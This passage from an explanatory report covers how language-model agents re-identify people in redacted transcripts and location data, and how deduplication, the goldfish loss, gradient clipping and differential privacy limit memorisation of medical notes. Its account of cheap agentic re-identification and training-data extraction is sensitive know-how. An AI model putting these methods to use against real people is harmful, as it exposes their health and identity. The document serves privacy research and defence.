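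Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". In Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, a spokesperson added that the company follows rigorous de-identification protocols in research where participants expect anonymity. Li objects that participants may have expected anonymity here too. The script for the general-workforce interviews promised that nothing people shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

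Lermen and colleagues repeated the exercise with a different agent. They judged that it correctly identified 9 of 33 scientists and named two people wrongly. No participant confirmed a match in either study, so these counts are estimates.

Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the correct identities were known. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked the agent to find the person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of one to four dollars per person. In a larger experiment, they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000. When the threshold was set so that 99% of proposed matches were correct, language models found 45.1% of the true matches, while an older statistical method adapted from an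 attack on Netflix ratings found 0.1%.

People who wrote more were much easier to identify. Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's posts about films into two artificial accounts, then tried to match the accounts. With 90% of proposed matches correct, they succeeded for 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A patient with years of notes is in a similar position to the users who mentioned ten or more films.

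The third study used location data, which companies often sell without names. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, recruited 43 people in Switzerland who agreed to let them attempt re-identification. They simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and workplace, and gave an agent only the coordinates and access to public sources. The researchers checked manually and found that 25 of the 43 were identifiable. The agent correctly named 18 of these 25 and gave a wrong name for one of the other participants. The average attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24. In a comparable 2007 study, a researcher named about 5% of 172 drivers.

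The methods in all three studies worked best on people with public information to match, such as a thesis, a LinkedIn page or an entry in a residential register. A discharge note usually has no public counterpart. Lermen and colleagues cite a test on anonymised court rulings in which even the best language models struggled to name the parties. Strangers may therefore find a redacted medical note harder to identify than these results suggest. But a colleague who knows when and why Ruth Adler was away from work could recognise her note without searching the web.

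### Can free text be both useful and anonymous?

Researchers had already concluded that the only reliable way to protect detailed structured data was not to release them, and Lermen and colleagues suggest that free text deserves the same reconsideration. The argument is that the details that make a text useful are the ones that identify its subject, that someone will be able to match those details to outside information, and that blurring them enough to prevent a match makes the text useless. If all three premises are true, free text can't be both useful and anonymous.

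Li, Wen and Li (2026) provide the best test of these premises in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*. From Anthropic's 1,250 transcripts, they took 53 that an agent had already linked to a particular person or small group. They rewrote these transcripts in several ways and had three models with web search try to identify the interviewees again. To measure how useful the rewritten transcripts remained, they paired facts about each interviewee's background with facts about what the interviewee said, since qualitative researchers typically want to connect the two. They then counted how many of the 4,758 pairs another model could still recover.

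| Treatment of the transcript | Interviewees identified, out of 53 | Pairs of facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction with Microsoft's Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a language model, short instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite by a language model, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| Repeated rewriting to hide eight fixed attributes | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| Rewriting tailored to each transcript | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
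| Word-by-word random noise, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |
| Word-by-word random noise, weakest setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |

The ranges for people identified cover the three attacking models. In the tailored method, a model with web search first lists the details that could identify the interviewee. A second model rewrites the transcript until it can no longer infer those details. This shows which passages have to change. The software restores the original text everywhere else, generates several replacements for those passages, and picks the version that reveals least. If versions tie, it picks the one that preserves more content.

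The first premise is only partly true. Tailored rewriting preserved 96% to 98% of the facts about what people said, so most of the loss was in facts about who they were. In the hospital's case, a model that suggests diagnoses needs symptoms and test results far more than the patient's job or home town. But a diagnosis can itself identify the patient if it is rare enough.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the attacker. The 53 transcripts were about 4% of the dataset, and the agent found no verifiable match for the rest. That share could grow as interviewees publish more and models improve. After ordinary redaction, one of the three attackers identified 40 people, while the other two identified 26 and 27, so a test with a single attacker can badly understate the risk.

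The third premise is too strong, at least for these interviews. Rewriting reduced the number of people identified from between 26 and 40 to at most 7 while preserving about three quarters of the paired facts. At least one attacker could still identify someone, and rewriting offers no guarantee against a better attacker. The argument therefore holds if "anonymous" means safe from any future attacker and "useful" means keeping every detail, but it fails for a hospital that can accept a small risk and the loss of some details.

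These results measure how much information survives in the text, not how much worse a model trained on it would be at diagnosis. Careless redaction can also remove a lot of harmless text. On Dutch general-practice notes, Hellemans and colleagues found that OpenAI's detector deleted 11.5% of the characters outside identifiers, compared with 0.3% for the model trained on hospital notes. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026), one language model found 98.3% of identifiers in children's cancer notes but raised 2,264 false alarms. Another reached similar recall with 679, so high recall doesn't always require deleting this much harmless text.

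### What the law counts as anonymous

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, data are anonymous if they don't relate to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, taking into account cost, time and available technology. A dataset's legal status can therefore change even if the data stay the same. Thees and colleagues argue that attacks costing a few dollars strengthen the case for treating location traces as personal data.

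The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applied this test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. According to the opinion, a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and regulators have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or obtain such data through queries, even unintentionally. Removing names from the notes helps the hospital meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it, because the model could still memorise a story that identifies someone.

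In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) and opened it to public comment until 30 October. *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft follows a ruling by the EU's highest court that identifiability depends on who holds the data. Redacted medical notes could therefore be anonymous for a cloud company that cannot identify the patients, but personal data for the hospital, which still has the originals. According to LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the Board also expects AI agents to make re-identification faster and cheaper.

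The European Commission proposed adding this holder-dependent test to the GDPR. The member states' negotiating position of October 2026 instead keeps the existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next.

US law gives hospitals a more mechanical option. Under the Safe Harbor rule of HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, a hospital must remove 18 types of identifier:

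- names, places smaller than a state, and all dates more precise than a year that relate to the patient
- phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers, fingerprints and other biometric data, and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

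Ages under 90 and the first three digits of most ZIP codes can stay. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient. Instead of following these rules, the hospital can have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

Data is easy to check against a list like this, but the list deals more with the form of the details than with what a reader could infer from them. The 3-anonymous table above contains only age bands, three-digit ZIP codes and diagnoses, none of which is on the list, yet Ruth Adler's neighbour could still learn from it that she has HIV.

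## Removing duplicates and altering the training loss

Even after perfect redaction, the notes describe what happened to patients, and a model can memorise those details too. The risk depends heavily on how often the model trains on them.

### Why repeated text is easier to extract

Each time a model trains on a passage, the gradient update makes that passage more probable. Training on other records then partly undoes this, because it changes the same parameters. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, followed one repeated story through training and saw the model repeatedly learn and partly forget it. If a passage appears only once in the data, the model has the rest of the epoch to forget it, whereas further copies reinforce it before that happens.

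The rate at which a language model reproduces a training passage grows faster than the number of copies in the training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated text from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often 100-character training passages appeared in it. Passages with ten copies appeared about 1,000 times as often as passages with one. Doubling the number of training epochs roughly tripled how often passages appeared, regardless of how many copies they had.

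In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data and then prompted the models with the text that preceded each one. One experiment used the same 50 items at every level of repetition. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, reproduced none of them after training on one copy of each, 36% with five copies, 90% with ten and 98% with fifty.

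Other models needed more repetition before items could be extracted. A larger experiment used different items for each number of copies. With ten copies, 88% of items could be extracted from Gemma-2-2B and 64% from Llama-3.2-1B, but almost none from Gemma-3-1B. With fifty copies, 62% could be extracted from Gemma-3-1B. The hospital therefore can't assume that a number of copies that is safe for someone else's model is safe for its own.

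Models can also reproduce text that appears only once in their training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined unprompted outputs in which the open model Comma had copied at least 50 tokens in a row. In 40% of them, the start of the copied passage occurred at least 100 times in the training data, but in 18% it occurred only once.

### How deduplication works

Deduplication means deleting repeated text before training. Comparing every pair of records takes too long on a large dataset, so Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) used two faster methods in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*.

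To find exact repeats, their software joins all the records into one long sequence, lists every suffix (the text from some position to the end) and sorts the list alphabetically. Suffixes that begin with the same passage end up next to each other. For the word "banana", the sorted suffixes are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The neighbours "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in the word. A single pass down the list finds every repeat, and if two records share at least 50 tokens in a row, the software deletes that stretch from one of them.

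A new date every few lines is enough to break up an exact match. To find near-duplicates, the software compares overlapping word sequences:

1. It lists every run of five consecutive words in each note. A 300-word note has 296 of them.
2. It defines the similarity of two notes as the number of runs they share divided by the number that appear in either, which is called the Jaccard index. Changing one word in the middle of a 300-word note replaces five runs, so the old and new versions share 291 out of 301, an index of 0.97.
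3. It estimates this index from short signatures, a technique called MinHash. A hash function turns each run into an effectively random number, and the software keeps only the smallest numbers. The more runs two notes share, the more often their smallest numbers agree.
4. It checks each likely pair by edit distance, and treats the notes as duplicates if the number of edits between them is less than 20% of the longer note's length.

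With Lee and colleagues' settings, two documents with a Jaccard index of $s$ become a likely pair with probability

$$1 - (1 - s^{20})^{450}.$$

This is 99.5% for an index of 0.8, 30% for 0.7 and under 2% for 0.6, so the filter has a fairly sharp cutoff.

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the web-text dataset C4, in which one 61-word sentence occurred more than 61,000 times. After one epoch on the original data, 1.9% of the tokens the model generated without a prompt belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. Removing near-duplicates lowered this to 0.19%, and removing exact repeats lowered it to 0.14%. The models trained on the deduplicated data predicted new text at least as well, and training took less compute because there was less data.

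Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from each of two of these models. The model trained on deduplicated data reproduced 68,090 different training passages, compared with 1.4 million for the model trained on the original data. But an attacker could still recognise the text it copied. A test that compared the model's probabilities with a reference model's distinguished copied text from new text with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.88 before deduplication.

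### What deduplication misses in medical notes

Suppose that one of Ruth Adler's notes records her HIV diagnosis, and that later notes repeat it in different ways.

| What the later note contains | Exact matching | Near-duplicate matching |
|---|---|---|
| An 80-word history, copied unchanged into an otherwise new note | Deletes the history | Misses it |
| The whole earlier note, with a new date and one changed dose | Deletes the long unchanged stretches | Deletes the note |
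| "Ruth Adler, HIV-positive" in an otherwise new note | Misses it (too short) | Misses it |
| "Ms Adler is taking antiretrovirals and her viral load is undetectable" | Misses it | Misses it |

Lowering the 50-token threshold far enough to catch the third case would also delete thousands of ordinary medical phrases. Catching the fourth requires software that compares meanings. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem in Python code. Near-copies of a program's text predicted how closely a model reproduced its wording, but programs with the same logic in different words predicted how closely the model reproduced its behaviour. The paper recommends removing duplicates by meaning as well as by wording. That is harder to justify for a hospital, because two notes about the same illness may record different stages of it, and a diagnostic model needs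 both.

Altered copies that survive a deduplication filter still add to memorisation. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) measured this with membership inference on planted sequences. The AUC was 0.59 for a single copy and 0.90 for ten exact copies. Replacing four tokens in the repeated copies lowered the AUC only to 0.87, and replacing about a third of the tokens lowered it to 0.68.

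Many revealing passages, including most of those in Ronaghi and colleagues' primary-care data, appear only once, so removing duplicates does not affect them. But fine-tuning for several epochs still trains the model on them repeatedly.

The most direct recent test of deduplication on real identifiers found no benefit. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) tested Pythia, a family of open models with ordinary and deduplicated versions, on 500 documents from its training data that contained an email address or phone number. He gave each model the text before the identifier and sampled 32 continuations. He counted a leak only if the model did not also produce the identifier after unrelated text. The ordinary 2.8-billion-parameter model leaked 12.8% of the identifiers and the deduplicated one leaked 14.0%, but the difference was not significant.

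The test was too small to detect a reduction of a few percentage points. Both versions trained on the same number of tokens, so the deduplicated model made about one and a half passes over its smaller dataset, and the extra repetition may have cancelled some of the benefit. But the result fits the pattern in Ruth Adler's notes. Pythia's developers removed near-duplicate documents, which does not remove an email address that appears in many different documents. Lee and colleagues themselves warn that deduplication is not enough to protect medical records.

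### The goldfish loss

Another option is to keep the text but never train the model to predict some of its tokens. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, call this the goldfish loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{goldfish}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens, $G_i$ is 1 if token $x_i$ counts towards the loss and 0 if it doesn't, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens that count. Leaving out every fourth token of a ten-token sentence gives:

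| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Ruth | Adler | was | diagnosed | with | HIV | in | March | 2019 | . |
| $G_i$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The loss is the average over the other eight tokens. The model still uses "diagnosed" and "March" as context for later words, but this sentence never trains it to produce them. To reproduce the sentence, it has to predict both words from general patterns in English, and after a wrong prediction its output usually diverges from the original.

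The protection is stronger for longer passages. Hans and colleagues give an example in which training skips every third token, and the model correctly predicts the trained tokens with probability 0.999 and the skipped ones with probability 0.95. It reproduces a 256-token passage 1% of the time, compared with 77% under ordinary training. For a 16-token passage, the figures are 75% and 98%.

A diagnosis is even shorter. In the example, "HIV" counts towards the loss, so an attacker who types "Ruth Adler was diagnosed with" supplies the word that was left out of the loss and asks for one that the model was trained to predict. Whether a phone number loses any tokens depends on chance. If a number takes up four tokens and each has a one-in-four chance of being left out, about 32% of numbers ($0.75^4$) lose none.

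The loss must leave out the same tokens every time a passage recurs, or the model will eventually train on all of them. Leaving out every fourth token fails when a doctor pastes a paragraph into a different place in a new note. Hans and colleagues therefore use a hash of the preceding 13 tokens to decide whether to leave out the next one, so a copied paragraph gets the same gaps wherever it appears. If the doctor changes a date, however, the next 13 tokens get new gaps, and the model may train on words it had previously skipped.

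In an extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for 100 epochs on 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorised 84 of them word for word with ordinary training, and none with the goldfish loss when it left out one token in four. In a more realistic test, they used the goldfish loss to train a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 2,000 articles, each repeated 50 times, mixed with 20 billion tokens of other text. Its output resembled those articles about as little as that of a model never trained on them. Benchmark scores hardly changed, but the model needed about a third more training tokens to predict new text as well as an ordinarily trained one.

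The method has since worked on larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) left out only 2% of tokens and measured overlap with the original text on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy. After 128 exposures to a text, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95, while goldfish models stayed below 0.4. *Apertus* (2025) reports that open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters scored about 0.18 however often they had trained on a text, which is no higher than for unrelated books.

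When Hans and colleagues used a stronger attack that searched 30 candidate continuations at once, the model trained with one token in three left out of the loss still resisted extraction, but models trained with fewer tokens left out revealed more than under ordinary decoding. A membership inference attack that adjusts the loss for how compressible the text is also still worked, identifying more than 60% of training articles at a false-positive rate of 0.1% in every setting they tested.

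### Early stopping, penalties and clipped gradients

Stopping training sooner is the simplest way to reduce repetition. The usual rule is to stop when the loss on held-out records is lowest, but in the Yale study memorisation was already well under way by then. Slack and Al Moubayed found the same in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025), which tested models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters fine-tuned on up to 5,000 records. Medical phrases were among those the models memorised most.

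They noticed that a model usually reproduces fragments of a passage before it can reproduce the whole, so they stop fine-tuning when, on average, 20% of the four- to six-token sequences in the model's continuations match the originals. They also tried adding a penalty to the loss whenever the model becomes much more confident about such a sequence than it was before fine-tuning. This penalty requires running the original model alongside the new one.

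| Method | Llama 3 8B: memorised | Performance lost | Llama 3 70B: memorised | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.0% | – | 25.7% | – |
| Early stopping on fragments | 8.1% | 8.7 | 11.6% | 7.9 |
| Penalty on fragments | 5.4% | 4.5 | 7.4% | 5.0 |
| Goldfish loss | 6.3% | 5.5 | 8.3% | 5.2 |

"Memorised" means that the model continued a training passage correctly for 20 tokens. The performance figures are percentage points below the best score under ordinary fine-tuning. The goldfish loss looks less effective here than in Hans and colleagues' experiments. One reason may be the short target, since many 20-token passages contain only a few tokens that the loss leaves out. Slack and Al Moubayed also describe the left-out tokens as randomly sampled, and if the sample changed between epochs, the model could have learned in one epoch the tokens left out in another.

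Another approach, known as clipping, caps the size of each record's gradient instead of changing the loss. Noor and colleagues found that clipping barely reduced accuracy and delayed extraction in some models. With 20 copies, it reduced the share of items extracted from Llama-3.2-1B from 95% to 39%. With 50 copies, however, the attack recovered every item, and in Gemma-3-1B clipping raised the rate from 62% to 83%. Clipping limits how far each copy can move the parameters, but 50 copies together can still move them a long way. The standard method for differential privacy combines clipping with random noise. When the researchers added the noise, they extracted nothing, but accuracy fell sharply.

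### Confining memorised text to removable neurons

Ghosal and colleagues tried to confine memorisation to neurons they could later delete. They reserved 30% of the neurons in certain layers as "memorization sinks" and kept the other 70% always on. Each training text had an identifier that switched on a fixed subset of the sinks and switched off the rest, so every copy of a text used the same subset. Training on other texts constantly overwrote what the shared neurons retained about any one text but rarely disturbed that text's sinks, so its details accumulated there. After training, the researchers removed all the sinks.

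In a simpler design, repeated texts updated only the reserved neurons, and all other texts updated only the general neurons. This failed because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated texts and came to depend on the reserved neurons, so deleting the reserved neurons damaged the model.

In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. These models predicted new text about as well as ordinary models. That is promising, but Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could still extract the stories. The method also requires knowing which texts are copies of each other. It still worked when identifiers were wrong 10% of the time, but much less well when they were wrong 50% of the time. The hospital could try giving all of a patient's notes the same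 identifier, so it would not have to match their wording.

The need for this special training is less clear than it was in 2025. Ghosal and colleagues argued that ordinary training mixes memorised text with general ability, and they struggled to remove natural-sounding passages after training without harming the model. But *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) identified a tiny fraction of parameters in ordinary Pythia models whose removal stopped extraction of the sampled passages and left the loss on other text unchanged.

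A model that no longer outputs memorised text may still contain the information. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), editing a model's weights made it about 10,000 times less likely to recall memorised text, but a classifier reading its internal activity detected the memorisation as well as before. An attacker would need the weights to exploit this, so it matters most if the hospital publishes its model.

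### When less copying doesn't mean less leakage

The main argument for these methods is that they require few resources. Deduplication reduces the compute needed for training, and the goldfish loss needs only a small change to the training code. They also complement formal guarantees. Kandpal and colleagues point out that many copies of a record can have a large combined effect even when differential privacy limits the effect of each one.

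The main objection is that most of the evidence concerns word-for-word copying. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that blocked every exact copy of training text. The model still output memorised information when given slightly restyled prompts, and sometimes when given the original ones.

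Suppressing exact copies can increase the number of close paraphrases. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) adjusted the internal activity of a Pythia model to discourage copying. At a weak setting, exact reproduction fell, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning to the original without matching it rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. However, similar meaning alone doesn't prove a leak.

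The objection is stronger for medical notes than for books, where the main concern is long copied passages. An attacker asking about Ruth Adler only needs to learn the name of her illness, and a test for 50 matching tokens would miss that leak.

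## What differential privacy promises

Redaction, deduplication and the goldfish loss each block particular ways a model can leak a record. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can change the outcome of training, and this limit holds for every attack on the finished model, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It is a definition that many algorithms can satisfy.

### A survey with two coin flips

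The idea behind differential privacy is easiest to see in randomised response, a technique that social scientists developed for asking about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) uses it to introduce the subject.

Suppose the hospital asks 10,000 patients whether they have ever used illegal drugs. Each patient secretly flips a coin. If it lands tails, the patient answers truthfully. If it lands heads, the patient flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. A patient who has used drugs therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one who hasn't says "yes" with probability 1/4.

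Drug users are three times as likely as non-users to answer "yes", and non-users are three times as likely as drug users to answer "no". The privacy parameter ε is the natural logarithm of this ratio, so here it is ln 3, or about 1.1. If a neighbour thought there was a 10% chance that Ruth Adler had used drugs, hearing her say "yes" would triple the odds from 1:9 to 3:9 and raise the chance to 25%, whereas a "yes" known to be truthful would raise it to 100%.

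The hospital can still estimate how common drug use is. If the true share is $p$, the expected share of "yes" answers is $1/4 + p/2$, so if 3,000 out of 10,000 patients answer "yes", the hospital would estimate that 10% have used drugs. The coin flips typically shift this estimate by about 0.9 percentage points. With only 100 patients, they would shift it by about 9 points.

An algorithm whose output depends on the data needs some randomness to be differentially private. Suppose an algorithm without randomness gives different outputs for two datasets. If we turn one dataset into the other by changing one record at a time, the output must change at some step. An attacker who knows all the other records can then tell from the output which version of the changed record was used. Redaction software and duplicate filters usually work without randomness, so they can't provide this guarantee, however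 thorough they are.

### The definition

A randomised algorithm $M$ satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

For the hospital, $M$ is the whole training process and its output is the finished model. $D$ could be all 10,000 notes, and $D'$ the same notes without one of Ruth Adler's. $S$ could be the set of models that correctly complete "Ruth Adler was diagnosed with". The probabilities come only from the random choices in training, so the guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows. It must also hold with $D$ and $D'$ swapped.

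Neighbouring datasets differ by one unit of data, such as a note or a patient. Some papers define this difference as adding or removing a unit, and others as replacing one. Replacing a unit amounts to removing one and adding another, so when δ is zero, a guarantee of ε for additions and removals implies only a weaker guarantee of 2ε for replacements. Values of ε are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

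The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ limits how many times more likely any outcome can become. At ε = 0 the model couldn't depend on the notes, so it would be useless. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.1, at ε = 1 it is 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is almost 3,000.

The other parameter, δ, allows for outcomes that break this limit. It has to be tiny because an algorithm that publishes each note in full with probability δ, and otherwise ignores the data, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With 10,000 notes and δ = 1/10,000, that algorithm would publish one note on average. Dwork and Roth call values of δ around one over the size of the dataset "very dangerous" for this reason. Yet *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a δ of that order as a common choice in the literature.

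This practice is less risky than it sounds, because the usual training methods don't publish whole records at random. They add Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve. An extremely large noise value can make an outcome far more likely with a note than without it. Such values are very rare, but because of them no finite ε covers every outcome, so these methods also need δ. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, point out that guarantees designed for Gaussian noise rule out any attack that sometimes succeeds and never raises a false alarm, which a pair of values for ε and δ doesn't do by itself.

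### What an attacker can achieve

Suppose an attacker tries membership inference on one of Ruth Adler's notes. The attacker's false-positive rate, α, is the chance of saying "yes" when the note was not in the data. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the chance of saying "yes" when it was. Differential privacy limits the true-positive rate to

$$\text{TPR} \le \min\{\,e^{\varepsilon}\alpha + \delta,\;\; 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\alpha-\delta)\,\}.$$

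The left-hand expression is the definition, with $S$ as the set of models that make the attacker say "yes". The right-hand expression comes from applying the definition to the models that make the attacker say "no".

The guarantee also limits how certain an attacker can become. When δ is negligible, seeing the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. An attacker who starts at 50% can therefore reach a probability of at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$.

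| ε | Most members detected at a 1% false-positive rate | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98.2% | 35.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 96.8% |

These are upper limits for an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset and how the training works, so most real attackers would do worse. But at ε = 8, the two parameters alone don't rule out a nearly perfect attack.

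### Why the real limit can be much lower

A limit calculated from one pair of ε and δ has to cover the leakiest algorithm that satisfies that pair, and a particular algorithm may leak much less. Every algorithm satisfies many pairs, since allowing a larger δ usually permits a smaller ε. Each pair limits the attacker's true-positive rate at every false-positive rate, and all these limits hold at once. Taking the lowest limit at each false-positive rate gives the trade-off curve.

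For algorithms based on Gaussian noise, a single number, μ, can often describe the whole curve. Under μ-Gaussian differential privacy, detecting a record is at least as hard as seeing one random draw from a bell curve of standard deviation 1 and guessing whether the curve is centred on 0 or on μ. The limit is then

$$\text{TPR} \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) + \mu\big),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

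According to Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, μ = 1 corresponds to ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 0.00001. At a false-positive rate of 1%, that pair allows an attacker to detect up to about 81% of members. But the same algorithm also satisfies ε = 2 with δ = 0.021, which allows only 9.5%. Nobody would advertise a δ of 0.021, because it could mean publishing one record in 50, but Gaussian noise doesn't fail that way. The full curve for μ = 1 gives a limit of 9.2%.

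The difference is just as large in real training. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) analysed an image classifier that other researchers had trained with ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001. At a false-positive rate of 10%, that pair allows a true-positive rate of more than 99.9%, while the full curve allows at most 61%. Gomez and colleagues found that μ = 1.57 described this curve almost exactly, which implies a maximum true-positive rate of about 22% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

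The curve gives less protection against an attacker who waits until nearly certain before claiming that a record is in the data. With μ = 1, the true-positive rate can be at most about 9 times the false-positive rate when the false-positive rate is 1%, but about 55 times when it is one in 100,000. A guarantee with ε = 4 and δ = 0 also limits the ratio to about 55.

### Repeated use, later processing and groups

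Privacy losses add up when an organisation uses the same data more than once, a property called composition. If one analysis satisfies (ε₁, δ₁) and another satisfies (ε₂, δ₂), releasing both results satisfies (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). The epsilons add because the probability ratios multiply. If Ruth Adler answered the drug question ten times with fresh coin flips, the total ε would be about 11, and ten "yes" answers would be $3^{10}$, or 59,049, times as likely from a drug user as from a non-user.

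Adding up epsilons overstates the privacy loss from many small releases with Gaussian noise. For these, the total μ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the individual μ values, so 100 releases with μ = 0.1 each have a total μ of 1, not 10. This matters for training, which repeatedly releases noisy summaries of the data as it updates the model.

The guarantee also holds whatever anyone later does with the output, provided they don't use the private data again. Dwork and Roth call this immunity to post-processing. It follows from the definition, which covers every set of outputs, because any event after the processing corresponds to some set of outputs before it. The hospital can therefore publish the model's weights, let strangers query it without limit or fine-tune it further on public text without weakening the guarantee. Fine-tuning the model on the notes again counts as a new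 release. If the hospital connects the model to a search tool that reads patients' files, the guarantee doesn't cover what the tool retrieves.

For groups, the guarantee weakens with size. If an algorithm satisfies (ε, δ) for one unit, then for $k$ units together it satisfies

$$\big(k\varepsilon,\;\; k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta\big).$$

The formula comes from removing the units one at a time and applying the definition at each step. Each step contributes another factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, which also multiplies the δ terms from the other steps.

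Suppose the hospital's guarantee covers single notes, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and Ruth Adler has ten notes. For all ten together, ε is 10 and δ is 0.81, which is practically no guarantee. The formula for δ rounds up, but adding the δ terms exactly still gives 0.13. If the guarantee had covered whole patients instead of single notes, the original values would have applied to all ten notes together. Better accounting can lower the calculated privacy loss from repeated analyses, but Dwork and Roth warn that it can't bring the same improvement for groups.

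### Smokers, shared secrets and relatives

Suppose a study of the hospital's data shows that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises the premiums of a smoker who was never a patient there. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this harm. Dwork and Roth argue that the study hasn't leaked the smoker's information, since it would have reached the same conclusion whether or not the smoker took part. This also applies to guesses based on population patterns, as in the experiment with Texas hospital records. If a smoker did take part, the guarantee hides that fact and the details in their record, and limits the extra risk from participating. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a 10% chance of losing insurance could rise to at most about 11%.

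Differential privacy protects a secret less well when it appears in many people's data. Suppose a company trains a model on private messages with a guarantee of ε = 0.5 for each user, and 20 of Ruth Adler's colleagues have discussed her diagnosis. Removing one colleague's messages leaves 19 other sources, so the model could learn the diagnosis without breaking the guarantee. For all 20 colleagues together, the guarantee weakens to ε = 10. It is still hard to tell whether a particular colleague discussed the diagnosis, but the guarantee does little to protect Ruth Adler, who may never have written a message herself.

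Genetic data fall between these cases. If Ruth Adler's sister gives her genome to a study, her record also contains information about Ruth, because sisters share much of their DNA. The guarantee limits what anyone can learn from that record, including what they can learn about Ruth. If Ruth's mother and two cousins also take part, the relevant ε is four times as large. If the study finds that a variant causes a disease, anyone who knows that the variant runs in the family can draw conclusions about Ruth.

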